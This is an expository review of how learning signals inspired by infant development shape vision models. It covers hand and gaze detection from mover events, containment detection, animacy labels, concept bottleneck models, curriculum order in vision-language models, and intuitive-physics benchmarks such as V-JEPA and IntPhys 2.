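An infant could also learn about hands by looking at its own. To test this, the researchers filmed two adults' hands from beside their heads and trained a detector on the footage. At a recall of 2%, its precision was about 15% on other people's freely moving hands, and its precision never reached 5% on hands that were handling objects. But an infant can also feel its hands move, which the cameras could not record. The simulated infant in *Baby Sophia* (2025) uses this extra information. It makes 10,000 steps of random movement, looks for things in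 view whose motion matches the movements of its own body, and treats them as its hands. This worked reliably, but the simulated infant only had to keep its own hands in view, which is easier than recognising someone else's.

### Using the same event to learn gaze

People tend to look at an object just before and as they take hold of it, so a mover event provides a probable label for a second concept, gaze direction. When the program detects a mover event, it finds the person's face and draws a line from the centre of the face to the cell where the event happened. It stores the line's direction with a summary of the edges in the face image.

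To estimate gaze direction in a new picture, the program summarises the face in the same way and finds the ten most similar faces in its memory. It then averages their gaze directions, giving more weight to the closest matches. This nearest-neighbour method requires no training beyond storing the examples. The result is a direction within the flat image, with no information about depth.

Many of the stored labels are wrong, because the event may be a false alarm or the person may be looking elsewhere. In the videos, people often looked towards the next location before they touched the object, so Harari used the face as it appeared 0.4 seconds before the middle of the event. The designer set this delay after watching the videos, so the program did not have to discover it. The program also used a ready-made face detector instead of learning to find faces, on the grounds that infants can find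 faces before they learn to follow gaze.

For the test, eight people each moved objects between marked spots on a table, about 50 times per video. The program learned from seven people and was tested on the eighth, so unlike in the hand test, the person was always new to it. Two adults judged the same face patches. The final test sets contained 807 of the original 887 images, because the researchers removed those in which the face detector failed or both adults were wrong by more than 30 degrees. This made the test easier for both the program and the adults.

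The journal article describes the program's accuracy as approaching that of adults. Harari gives figures for a slightly different selection of the images, counting an answer as correct if it was within 20 degrees of the direction to the object:

| Judge | Correct within 20 degrees |
|---|---|
| Program | 71% |
| First adult | 70% |
| Second adult | 81% |
| Chance | 34% |

The program matched one adult and scored ten points below the other. But the adults saw only a small, low-resolution picture of a face. In ordinary life they would also see the objects on the table and the movement of the arm.

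### Whether infants could use this signal

A program that learns from mover events shows that the signal can be enough, given the program's other abilities, but it doesn't show whether infants get the same signal from their surroundings. Deák, Krasno and colleagues (2014), in *Watch the hands*, filmed 35 mothers playing at home with infants aged 3 to 11 months. While the mother was holding a toy, the infants spent 47% of the time looking at it. They spent only 14% looking at anything other than toys, including her face, her body and their own bodies.

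The researchers then examined where infants looked after glancing at their mother's face while she was looking at an object. The infant's next look went to that object 7.3 times as often as to an interesting sight in another direction. For the youngest group, aged three to five months, the ratio was 5.9. The infants were rarely following her gaze itself, since she was usually moving the object as well. But they could still learn from the pairing of her gaze with an interesting sight.

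When the mothers looked at a toy they were not holding, it was usually one they were about to pick up or had just put down, which supports the gaze model's assumption about timing. However, they spent 81% of the session looking at the infant's face, sometimes while holding up a toy. In those cases, the program would record the toy's direction as the gaze direction of a face looking straight ahead. The actors in the 2012 videos had no infant to watch, so their gaze probably gave more accurate labels than a real mother's would.

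Deák and colleagues propose instead that infants learn by reinforcement. Looking where the mother looks tends to bring a rewarding sight, so infants do it more. This requires no built-in detector for one thing moving another. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* (2021) describes an earlier robot that learned to follow gaze from feedback about whether an object ended up in the centre of its view. The infants in that study learned in stages, as the researchers had predicted from the robot. Gaze may not be the main cue. Yu and Smith (2013), in *Joint Attention without Gaze Following*, tracked the eyes of one-year-olds and their parents during play and found that the pairs could coordinate their attention through hand and eye movements together, without the infant following the parent's gaze.

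The mover account makes predictions that would help distinguish it from these alternatives. If it is right, the first hands infants recognise should be ones handling objects, and infants who repeatedly see an artificial device move things should begin to expect it to behave like a hand. Monkeys raised with such a device might also come to represent it in brain regions that normally respond to hands. Researchers have since tested the gaze model on children who gained sight late.

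### Containment as a contradiction between two objects

The same group later applied the approach to containment, the relation of one thing being inside another. Infants respond to containment from about two and a half months, before they show a similar grasp of support, in which one thing rests on another. In *Discovering 'containment'* (2016), Ullman, Dorfman and Harari sought to explain why containment comes so early and why it comes before support. They published a fuller version in the journal *Cognition* as *A Model For Discovering 'Containment' Relations* (2019).

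Their signal is paradoxical occlusion. Normally, an object that hides part of another is in front of it. But a toy in an open box hides part of the back of the box, while the front of the box hides part of the toy. By that rule, each object is in front of the other, and the program uses this contradiction as a sign of containment.

To detect containment, the program has to determine which object is in front at each point along the border between them. The nearer object owns the border, because the border is where that object ends. The program uses motion to identify the owner. It measures the velocity of the border, *V*_b, and the velocities of the regions on either side, *V*₁ and *V*₂, then compares |*V*₁ − *V*_b| with |*V*₂ − *V*_b|. The region with the smaller difference owns the border, since an object's edge moves with the object. If a toy moves left across a stationary box and the border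 moves left with it, the toy owns the border.

When a hand lowers the toy into the box, the toy at first covers part of the box and owns the border between them. Once the toy passes behind the front rim, the box starts to cover the toy and owns the border instead. The program detects this switch and reports containment if it happens within the region of the box, with the final owner as the container. Ownership doesn't switch if the hand puts the toy in front of the box, where the toy owns the border throughout, or behind it, where the box does.

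A photograph contains no movement, so the program first needs short videos of each object. In these, a hand moves a toy for a total of two seconds, or a container for eight. The front and back of an open box move differently in the image, which reveals an internal border along the rim. The program stores each object's appearance, its borders and their owners, and can then recognise the same borders in a still picture.

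In a still, the program counts the border pixels that belong to the toy, *o*, and those that belong to the container, *c*, and calculates

paradoxical ratio = min(*o*, *c*) / (*o* + *c*)

If the toy owns 60 pixels of the border and the box owns 40, the ratio is 0.4. This is above the researchers' threshold of 0.2, so the program reports that the toy is inside the box. If the toy owns 95 pixels and the box owns 5, the ratio is 0.05, which means the toy is in front of the box.

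| Test | Number of items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving scenes: inside, or in front or behind | 176 clips | 91% |
| Still images from a low angle: inside, in front or behind | 176 images | 89% |
| Still images from low and high angles | 351 images | 82% |

Two-thirds of the clips showed no containment, so always answering "not inside" would have scored about 66% on the first test. Guessing randomly among the three relations in the second test would have scored about 33%. The program also estimated how tightly each toy fitted, based on the share of the rim that the toy touched. These estimates correlated at 0.71 with the judgements of five adults.

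### Why support should come last

From a high angle, the toy is fully visible against the inside of the box. The front rim hides none of it, so there is no contradiction, and the program at first treats the toy as simply in front of the box. It has to use the rim to divide the box into front and back parts before it can group together the scenes in which the toy covers only the back part. Ullman and colleagues suggest two ways an infant could then link this group with containment: a small change of viewpoint turns one kind of scene into the other, and in both cases the toy moves when the box moves.

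Support is harder because the upper edge of a closed box separates two visible surfaces that meet with no gap in depth, so they move almost together. In a simulation with rotating cubes, the program's average confidence in the edge was 2.37 for open cubes and 0.28 for closed ones. The model therefore learns low-angle containment first, then high-angle containment, then support.

Psychologists already knew that infants understand containment before support, so the model explains that part of the order after the fact. The rest of the order is a prediction. The 2019 article describes it as consistent with what is known, but notes that nobody had tested high-angle containment at such early ages. The model makes a sharper prediction about covering, as when someone lowers an upturned box over a toy. Infants of two and a half months can distinguish this from someone putting the box in front of the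 toy, but in the experiment that showed this, they had first seen the open side of the box. The model predicts that infants who have not seen the rim will fail to make the distinction.

### How much the designers supplied

The hand model and the containment model both use a built-in event, but the hand model leaves more to learning. A mover event is a rough hint that is wrong about a third of the time, yet the finished detector can find a hand at rest or in mid-air, which the original rule could not. Paradoxical occlusion is much closer to a definition of containment. In the first two tests, the program learns what each object looks like and where its borders are, then applies a rule that its designers wrote. This rule is nearer to built-in content than to a learning signal. The program discovers a new category only for the high-angle relation, where it sorts scenes into four groups without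 labels.

The containment data were also small and tidy, with seven containers and five stuffed animals filmed by a stationary camera. The program had already seen every object in the tests. In the introductory videos, the hand wiggled the containers to make the rim easier to detect. The researchers expected the model to work on new containers once it could find borders in unfamiliar objects, but they did not test this.

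In both projects, people chose the signal because they already knew what the program was supposed to learn. Ullman and colleagues acknowledge that they built the guiding signals into the model before learning began. They suggest that a long period of unsupervised training, serving as a substitute for evolution, might discover useful signals by itself, which would also answer Sutton's objection.

### Learning signals in deep networks

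The idea had some influence on deep learning, at least as an argument. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) uses the hand model as its example of why a brain might need to generate its own training signals for things that matter to the animal but don't stand out statistically. Later experiments tested parts of the idea on a much larger scale.

Border ownership, on which the containment model depends, may not have to be built in. Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025), in *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, examined PredNet, a deep network trained only to predict the next frame of video from car-mounted cameras. They showed it squares on a plain background and picked out the units that responded to one edge of a square but received no direct input from the others. In the network's higher layers, 20% to 40% of these units responded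 differently depending on which side of the edge the square was on, compared with 5% expected by chance. The effect disappeared when they trained the same network on sequences of identical frames. Disabling the border-ownership units in the original network also harmed its predictions more than disabling the same number of other units.

A general task had therefore produced one of the abilities that Ullman's group wrote by hand. Getting from border ownership to containment may be harder, since *Spatial relation categorization in infants and deep neural networks* found that general-purpose networks struggled to match infants on containment.

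*Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of a motion signal. Earlier researchers had trained networks to predict, from a single frame, which regions had moved in a video. Li's group extended this to 7,163 hours of video, about two-thirds of it filmed from cars. Their program groups neighbouring pixels that move in nearly the same way and treats each group as a probable object. A network then learns from single frames to give similar internal codes to pixels in the same group and different codes to pixels in different groups. Once trained, it can separate objects in a still photograph.

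The second round resembles the later rounds of the hand model. The trained network proposes objects in frames where motion alone gave an incomplete outline, and the program checks each proposal against the motion. It accepts a proposal only if at least 40% of the outline lies on a visible change in motion and no more than 5% of the interior does. This raised the number of usable frames from 195 million to 421 million without any new video.

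Li and colleagues compared their networks with DINOv3, a leading self-supervised model that learns from images without a special signal for objects. Their small network estimated depth with an average error of 4.4%, against 5.2% for the small DINOv3, and their large network had an error of 4.2%, against 4.4% for the large DINOv3. In detecting objects in three dimensions, their small network scored higher than the small DINOv3 (50.8 against 47.2), but their large network scored lower than the large DINOv3 (52.9 against 56.4). The two large networks scored almost the same on a test of planning a car's route.

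The advantage in object detection shrank, as Sutton's argument would predict, but the advantage in depth remained at the large size. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signal, because the two families of networks differed in architecture and training data. All four tests also used driving scenes, which favours a model trained largely on driving video.

The signal in this study is also more general than a mover event. It indicates which pixels belong together, much as common motion did for the infants who watched Kellman and Spelke's moving rod, but not which objects are hands or agents. *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* (2026) instead takes a signal from the learner's own behaviour. Its networks learned to give similar codes to views that occurred close together in time. They recognised objects better when the training images followed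 toddlers' eye movements than when they followed random eye movements or none. Adults' eye movements gave a similar result, so the benefit is not specific to toddlers' gaze.

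## Teaching animacy and goals first: a controlled comparison

Treger and Ullman tested their proposal by training pairs of nearly identical networks to predict where an actor will go next. Only one network in each pair received an early concept, such as whether the actor is animate. That network scored higher in every comparison, usually with a perfect score. However, the concept came as a label that supplied much of the answer, so the experiments are better evidence that labels help than that learning in an infant-like order helps.

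### The scenes and the two networks

Each frame contains icons of two objects and an actor, which may be animate (a person, an animal or a hand) or inanimate (such as a book, a flower or a suitcase). The basic task is the network version of the Woodward test described earlier, in which animate actors follow their object to its new place and inanimate ones repeat their earlier path.

To make the prediction, BLIP, an existing model that produces text from pictures, first describes each frame as a short list such as "cake, bag, girl". BERT, an existing language model, then receives the lists for all the frames and answers "left" or "right". The researchers trained both models further on these tasks. They compared two versions that differ only in how the list describes the actor, which is "girl" in the version they call "naive" and "animate girl" in the one they call "cognitive".

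The input did not include an explanation of what "animate" implied, so the network had to learn that from examples. In *From Infants to AI*, the conference version of the study, Treger and Ullman compare the labels to arbitrary markers such as "goo" and "not goo". BERT's original training had already included the real words, so the researchers repeated the test with strings of zeros and ones instead and got similar results. Before the extra training, both versions performed at about chance.

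### Predicting the next move

In the first experiment, the test scenes contained familiar actors with new objects. The naive network had to infer every actor's type from its behaviour. With 320 training examples, the cognitive network reached a perfect score after 100 passes through the data, while the naive network was still at about 80% after 1,000.

The second experiment used five frames. The actor first shows how it behaves with one pair of objects, then meets a new pair, and the network predicts its next move. One demonstration is enough to predict how an unfamiliar actor will behave, because an actor that changed sides to follow its object the first time will do so again. Both networks trained on 640 examples with familiar actors and then on 640 more. In one condition the second round had the same actors, and in another the test had new ones.

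In two further conditions, the researchers flipped the layout, so that the objects at the top of the frame moved to the bottom. One condition used familiar actors and the other used new ones.

The goal experiment used a single frame and only animate actors. Each actor had one favourite object, which it preferred to every alternative, and appeared with it ten times in training. The cognitive network's description included the favourite, as in "girl with goal cake". The test paired the same actors and favourites with new alternatives. The researchers ran every experiment 15 times with newly generated scenes and averaged the results:

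| Task | Training examples | Cognitive | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three frames, familiar actors | 320 | 100% | about 80% |
| Three frames, familiar actors | 1,280 | 100% | 87% |
| Five frames, familiar actors | 640 | nearly 100% | 58% |
| Second round, familiar actors | 640 more | 100% | 75% |
| Second round, new actors | 640 more | 100% | 65% |
| Second round, flipped layout | 640 more | nearly 100% | 68% |
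| Second round, flipped layout and new actors | 640 more | nearly 100% | about 63% |
| Goals | 320 | 100% | about 82% |

The naive network did worse with five frames than with three. The extra frames contain a demonstration, but they also complicate the rule. Without the label, a network has to combine the sides of three moves, and the answer is "right" exactly when an odd number of them went right. This is a parity of three bits, one more than in the three-frame task. The label makes the first two moves unnecessary, so the cognitive network can ignore the demonstration.

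The test with new actors is easier for the cognitive network, which is given a label for whether each actor is animate. Once it has learned what the label implies, the actor's identity no longer matters. The naive network has to judge an unfamiliar actor from its behaviour, as the infants in Luo and Baillargeon's box experiment did.

The second rounds also involved further training, so they mostly measure how fast a network adapts. On the flipped layouts, the cognitive network started above its original starting point but needed about 50 passes to approach a perfect score, so only part of the skill had carried over from the first layout. The naive network started roughly where it had the first time.

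### Learning animacy from movement

The decomposition experiment comes closest to the infant studies, because no version received the animacy label at test time. The researchers added two frames to the start of each five-frame sequence. The actor counted as animate if it changed position between these two frames, since it had moved by itself, and as inanimate otherwise.

The cognitive network first learned to classify actors from this movement, using 320 training examples, and made no errors after 20 passes. It then used these classifications to learn the five-frame task from 640 examples. Because the classifier was perfect, this second stage effectively repeated the earlier experiment, with near-perfect results. The naive network received all seven frames at once and trained only on the final answer. It reached about 60% accuracy with 640 examples, 74% with 1,280 and 85% with the largest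 set.

The cognitive network used 960 training examples in all, so its advantage did not come from training on more scenes. It did get three other kinds of help: an animacy label in every first-stage example, training on animacy before prediction, and the researchers' choice of which frames were relevant to which task. The naive network had to learn that the first two frames indicated what kind of actor was in the scene.

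The gain is therefore not evidence for self-supervised learning, although a small change would make the experiment self-supervised. A program could produce the animacy label without human help by comparing the actor's position in the first two frames, much as mover events are used to label probable hands. This would be trivial with icons but a real test in natural video, where motion is a less reliable sign of animacy because a sleeping cat stays still and a leaf can move in the wind.

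### What the label gives away

In the three-frame task, the label leaves the cognitive network with only the exclusive-or rule to learn. The network's speed in learning to use this meaningless marker is a real finding, but most of the naive network's difficulty was in extracting the information the marker replaced.

The goal label reveals even more. If the description says "girl with goal cake" and lists a cake on the left, the network can answer by finding the word "cake" a second time. This also explains why it immediately handled new actors and new goals. The naive network started again at chance on the new actors, but a single frame contains no clue to a stranger's favourite object, so no model could have done better before further training. This result is better described as missing information than as limited transfer, the term Treger and Ullman use.

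Animacy was useful here because the researchers wrote the rule that made actors behave differently according to their animacy. If they had made red actors follow objects and blue ones repeat their paths, a colour label would presumably have worked as well. The results therefore do not show that animacy in particular is a useful concept for vision. That depends on how well it predicts behaviour in ordinary scenes, where animals sometimes change goals.

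Several controls would help to separate the possible explanations:

- **Joint training.** One network would see all seven frames and learn to report both the actor's type and its next move, in a single round. It would have the same labels as the cognitive network but no fixed order. If it did equally well, the order would not matter.
- **An irrelevant label.** Each actor would carry a marker unrelated to its behaviour. This would confirm that the content of the label matters, and that the extra word does not help in some other way.
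- **A better-tuned baseline.** The researchers did not search exhaustively for good training settings. The pentomino task had once seemed to need shape labels, until better methods solved it without them.
- **Natural video.** BERT received clean lists of words, so the experiments barely tested the difficulties of seeing.

The third control matters more because the naive network's score changed between versions of the study. The first draft of *From Infants to AI* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) reported that this network performed at chance in the decomposition experiment with 1,280 training examples. In later versions, it scored 74% with the same number. The cognitive network still does much better in the final comparison, but the naive network's score probably depends on details of the training, given how much it changed.

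Treger and Ullman defend the icons by pointing out that infants succeed with similarly simple displays. That is a fair answer for a comparison with infants, but it leaves open whether the same help would matter to a model that learns from millions of hours of video.

### Evidence from concept bottleneck models

Researchers working with medical and bird images have already run some of these missing controls. A concept bottleneck model is a network that first predicts a set of concepts chosen by people, such as "bone spur" or "red wing", and then bases its final answer only on those predictions. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared several ways to train one.

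The first task was to grade the severity of arthritis in about 36,000 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had marked on each image. The second was to identify 200 species in about 12,000 photographs of birds, using 112 attributes such as beak shape. In the staged version, the network first learned to predict the concepts, then learned to predict the answer from those predictions. In the joint version, it learned both at once but still had to base its answer on its concept predictions. A "multitask" network also learned both at once, but could base its answer on anything in the image.

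| Training | X-rays: error in grade | Birds: species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts first, then answer | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Both at once, through the concepts | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Both at once, no bottleneck (multitask) | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The X-ray errors are root mean squared errors, which measure the typical distance from the correct grade. All three methods that used concept labels beat training on the final answer alone. Staged and joint training gave the same result, so the order of training apparently made no difference.

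For birds, learning the concepts first and relying on them was the worst of the four methods, and the best was the multitask network, which had the same labels but didn't have to rely on them. One reason the X-ray results differed is that radiologists use the ten X-ray concepts to decide the grade, whereas the 112 bird attributes omit much of what distinguishes one bird from another. Animacy in the icon scenes is more like the X-ray concepts, because the scenes are designed so that it helps determine the answer.

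The cognitive network is not exactly comparable to the bird network. A description such as "animate girl" adds a concept and keeps the actor's identity, so the cognitive network never had to discard information as the bird network did. It should therefore avoid the drawback of a bottleneck. But this difference makes the multitask result the more relevant one, and that result suggests that much of the gain might remain if the network learned animacy and prediction together.

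Other results from Koh and colleagues are more favourable to the proposal. On X-rays, the bottleneck models matched the ordinary network's accuracy with far fewer training images. The researchers also trained a simple linear classifier on the ordinary networks' internal values to check whether those networks had learned the concepts on their own. For birds, the classifier got 9.3% of attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. Training on the final answer had therefore produced a weaker version of the concepts. Treger and Ullman make a similar claim about their naive network, but they inferred it from the network's performance on new tasks and did not examine its internal values.

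An explicit concept also lets a person correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a bone spur the model predicted is actually a flaw in the image, she can change that one prediction and the grade will change with it. When Koh's group simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially.

### When a taught concept is not what the network uses

Later work on these models found that a network can score well on a concept without having learned it. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes that people had marked in the same bird photographs, with no access to the images. The best classifier named the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while popular concept models achieve more than 70%. The human markings contain errors, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, but the gap is still large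 enough to matter.

Part of the explanation is how Koh's group prepared the labels. To reduce noise, they gave every bird of a species the same attributes, by majority vote. These labels match what annotators saw in the individual photograph only about 82% of the time. For example, a bird facing the camera may be labelled with the colour of its hidden tail. A network can still get such labels right by identifying the species and predicting its usual attributes, so the "concept" encodes the species, a problem researchers call leakage.

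Saralajew and colleagues then made a network judge each attribute from a small patch of the image. The accuracy with which they could predict species from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the human markings supported. Even then, the network often judged attributes of the wings, body or tail from the head.

The same could happen with animacy. In most of the icon experiments, an actor has the same label in every scene, so a network could learn that girls are "animate" and suitcases are not without learning anything about movement. That would not help it classify a box that starts to move by itself. The decomposition experiment reduces this risk by showing the movement, but a stricter test would use actors whose appearance gives no clue about whether they are animate.

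The irrelevant-label control is also informative. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, a 2026 paper, tested a method that assigns concepts to particular bird species and looks for them only in photographs of those species. Models using random words instead of real concepts were nearly as accurate as an ordinary network, because the presence of a label gave away the species. When the researchers looked for every concept in every photograph, accuracy dropped, and real concepts did only slightly better than random words.

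A related check is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and train again. If accuracy does not drop, it did not come from the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes this check and finds no sign of leakage in its model, so leakage is avoidable.

Labels have become cheap. In the random-word study, a commercial language model annotated images for about 14 cents per concept, taking about two minutes for each. Choosing the right concepts is the more lasting problem. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the chosen set limits how far a model can be both accurate and interpretable. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) adds that these models can be fragile when the input changes slightly, and that correcting a concept can have unpredictable effects. Adding a short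 list of infant concepts to what a model learns is therefore safer than making the model rely on those concepts alone.

### Taking the idea to vision-language models

Treger and Ullman propose training the visual part of vision-language models on early visual tasks and concepts. They focus on the visual part because infants learn many of these concepts by looking, before they have much language, and because there is evidence that the human visual system itself recognises relations and interactions. Researchers could then measure whether the model performs better and whether it behaves more like people. The conference version suggests that the model might learn the concepts without labels, by self-supervised methods.

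The large models they tested already identified actors as animate or inanimate with 98% accuracy, yet most did not use this to predict what animate actors would do. This complicates the plan, because more training in recognising animacy would add little to such models. They would need to learn what animacy implies about an actor's behaviour, as the cognitive network did from hundreds of examples with known outcomes.

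Nobody appears to have carried out the full proposal, which is to teach animacy or goals first and then reuse them, but several projects have tried parts of it. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught early concepts directly. They made 1.5 million animated clips about hidden objects and solid barriers, many modelled on infant experiments, and used them to train an existing 16-billion-parameter video model to generate the second half of each clip from the first.

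Twenty people then compared the model's videos with those of 13 other models, without knowing which model had made which video. The model came third overall, well ahead of the others that extend a clip from its last frame. But its test questions came from the same 150 scene designs as its training clips, which no other model had trained on. Zhang and colleagues did not include the unmodified version of the model in the comparison, and they acknowledge that differences in architecture could explain some of the gap. The model did best with objects hidden by a moving screen and came only eighth on collisions. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the concepts helped it learn anything harder.

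Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, tested whether an early concept helps with a later one. Daniel Harari, who worked on the hand and gaze models, is a co-author. The team started from a model that learns words by matching a caregiver's speech to video from one child's head camera. They added a second objective that matches the speech to individual objects tracked over several frames. The model's accuracy at choosing which of four pictures matches a word rose from 70.2% to 72.8%. Removing the object objective brought it back down to 70.3%.

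The gain is small and comes from a single training run, and recognition of "ball" fell from 86% to 75%. Despite the title, the model learned about objects and words at the same time. A ready-made program outlined the objects in the child's video, so the model did not discover them itself. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision-language model from scratch on recordings of infants' experience. They made the training data resemble an infant's but did not teach any early concept first.

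The closest large-scale test of order uses no infant concepts at all. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, gave existing vision-language models further training in three skills: seeing details in pictures, reasoning about text, and reasoning about pictures. For the first skill, they selected questions that a model could answer from a written description of a picture but not from the picture itself, so that the difficulty lay in seeing. They trained some models on one skill at a time and others on all the material mixed together, for the same total number of steps. The mixed version is the joint-training control that the icon experiments lacked. Average scores on four tests of visual mathematics were:

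| Further training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 45.2% |
| All skills mixed | 40.7% | 49.6% |
| Seeing, text reasoning, visual reasoning | 42.3% | 51.1% |
| Text reasoning, seeing, visual reasoning | 42.9% | 50.8% |
| Visual reasoning, text reasoning, seeing | 37.7% | 50.0% |

Staged training beat mixed training by about 1.5 points on both models. The models did better when training on seeing came before training on visual reasoning, though seeing did not have to come first overall. The poor result for the reversed order might be due to forgetting, since those models were trained on visual reasoning first and then on other things. However, the older model's scores on tests of seeing also fell, from 77.2% to 74.2%, even though it was trained on seeing last.

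The comparison with mixed training is flawed because Wu and colleagues let the image-processing part of the model change during staged training but kept it fixed during mixed training. Some of the 1.5 points may come from that difference. The newer model's results support this suspicion, because even the reversed order scored slightly higher than the mixture. The comparisons between different orders avoid this problem, and they show a large effect for the older model (4.6 points) but only about one point for the newer, stronger one.

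## Must object knowledge be built in? Tests with impossible events

Objects offer a more direct test of built-in knowledge than animacy does, because only some models start with a representation of objects. Researchers compare models with and without one using violation-of-expectation tests, in which they measure a model's prediction error, called surprise, instead of an infant's looking time. This error can also rise for reasons unrelated to physics, and in 2026 researchers found one such reason in the best-known benchmark.

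### Models that start with objects

ADEPT, a 2019 model by Kevin Smith, Lingjie Mei and colleagues, has both objects and physics built in. Elizabeth Spelke was one of the co-authors. The model processes a video in three steps:

1. Recognition networks turn each frame into a list of objects with rough properties, such as position, size and colour. The list leaves out their exact shape.
2. A physics simulator moves these objects forward in time, with some random noise to allow for uncertainty.
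3. A particle filter keeps many guesses at once about which objects are present and where, including objects behind a screen. When a new frame arrives, the guesses that fit it gain weight.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the new frame's probability under these weighted guesses. A frame with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a surprise of 6.9. If a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen drops to reveal nothing, surprise is high because almost every guess included a ball. On scenes based on infant experiments, ADEPT beat standard networks at picking out the impossible events and often did as well as people. But ADEPT's designers supplied the physics, so its results cannot show whether a model could learn physics.

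PLATO, a model that Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, has to learn the physics but is given the objects. Each frame comes with a mask, or outline, of every object, and PLATO keeps each object in the same slot from frame to frame. One network compresses each outlined object into a short code. A second network, which has a memory, predicts each object's next code from that object's history and from the other objects. PLATO then turns the predicted codes back into an image. Its surprise score is the squared difference between the pixels of that image and those of the real frame, added up over the video.

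Piloto's group tested five principles: objects persist, move along continuous paths, do not pass through each other, keep their properties, and do not change direction without a cause. PLATO's prediction error was higher for impossible events than for possible ones on all five, and it needed as little as 28 hours of video to learn this. The group also trained "flat" versions that compressed the whole scene into a single code, including one with more capacity than PLATO. These did much worse, so the group concluded that learning physics depended critically on representing separate objects.

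Ronan Riochet and colleagues had found a similar pattern with *IntPhys* (2018), the first benchmark of this kind. Models that predicted the movement of object masks did better than models that predicted pixels. Both comparisons favour built-in objects, but only over the methods the researchers tried for learning from raw video.

### V-JEPA and its measure of surprise

V-JEPA, a model from Meta, has no built-in objects and does not predict pixels. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, explain how it learns by filling gaps in video. Each training clip has 16 frames and lasts three seconds. The program cuts it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames deep, and then repeats these steps:

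1. It hides large blocks of the picture for the whole clip.
2. The encoder, a neural network, turns the visible patches into codes, which are lists of numbers.
3. The predictor, a smaller network, uses these codes to predict the codes of the hidden patches.
4. A second copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the target codes.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the predicted codes closer to the targets.

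The second encoder's weights are a running average of the first encoder's, so the targets change slowly. This helps prevent the encoders from giving every patch the same code, which would make prediction trivial and the codes useless.

A model that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every leaf on a windblown tree. V-JEPA's encoder can drop such unpredictable details from its codes and keep what is predictable, such as where a rolling ball will be in half a second.

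To measure surprise, the researchers give the trained model *C* frames of context, starting at time *t*, and have it predict the codes of the next *M* frames:

*S*ₜ = ‖ *p*(*f*(context)) − *g*(what came next) ‖₁

Here *f* is the encoder, *p* the predictor and *g* the second encoder, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The program slides this window along the video and averages the results. It then labels the video with the higher average in each pair as impossible. Random guessing would score 50%.

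### Results on the first three benchmarks

Garrido and colleagues used three benchmarks. IntPhys uses simple computer-generated scenes to test whether a model can recognize that objects persist, move continuously and keep their shape. GRASP also uses simulated scenes but covers ten properties, including gravity and collisions. InfLevel uses videos of real objects and tests three properties.

The largest V-JEPA model picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A model that predicts pixels and two large vision-language models scored only slightly above untrained networks. For a closer look, Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller V-JEPA five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks:

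| Benchmark and property | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys: permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys: continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys: constant shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP: permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP: continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP: support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP: gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP: inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel: permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

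The untrained networks are an important control because they have learned no physics. They still scored above 50% on GRASP, where they could exploit accidental differences between the videos.

V-JEPA showed no significant gain over them on solidity in GRASP or InfLevel, on collisions or constant colour in GRASP, or on gravity in InfLevel. The InfLevel failures are weak evidence about physical knowledge, because the tests rely on an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom, and V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds of video at a time. The failure on collisions is harder to dismiss. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the model's frame rate is too low to capture precise interactions, or that such interactions are too rare in its training videos.

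The amount of video mattered less than its type. A model trained on 128 hours of instructional videos, less time than a five-month-old has spent awake, still scored over 70% on every IntPhys property. Another model, trained on short clips of people performing simple actions with objects, scored almost at chance. However, the researchers fixed total training at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the instructional-video model processed its 128 hours about two thousand times.

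Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. If the scores measure intuitive physics, this conclusion holds for machines. In that case, the flat versions of PLATO may have failed because of how they learned, not because a learner must start with objects. The result would still not show how infants acquire the same knowledge.

### IntPhys 2

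Four months later, a Meta team that included several of the same researchers published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,416 realistic videos, made with a video-game engine, have shadows, varied backgrounds and, in many cases, a moving camera. They cover permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (the principle that objects keep their shape and structure).

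The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle on it. The ball should hit the obstacle and change course if there is one, and roll straight on if there isn't. The impossible versions swap these two motions, so the ball passes through the obstacle or swerves with nothing in its way. Each motion is possible in one scene and impossible in the other, so a model cannot succeed by treating every swerve as impossible.

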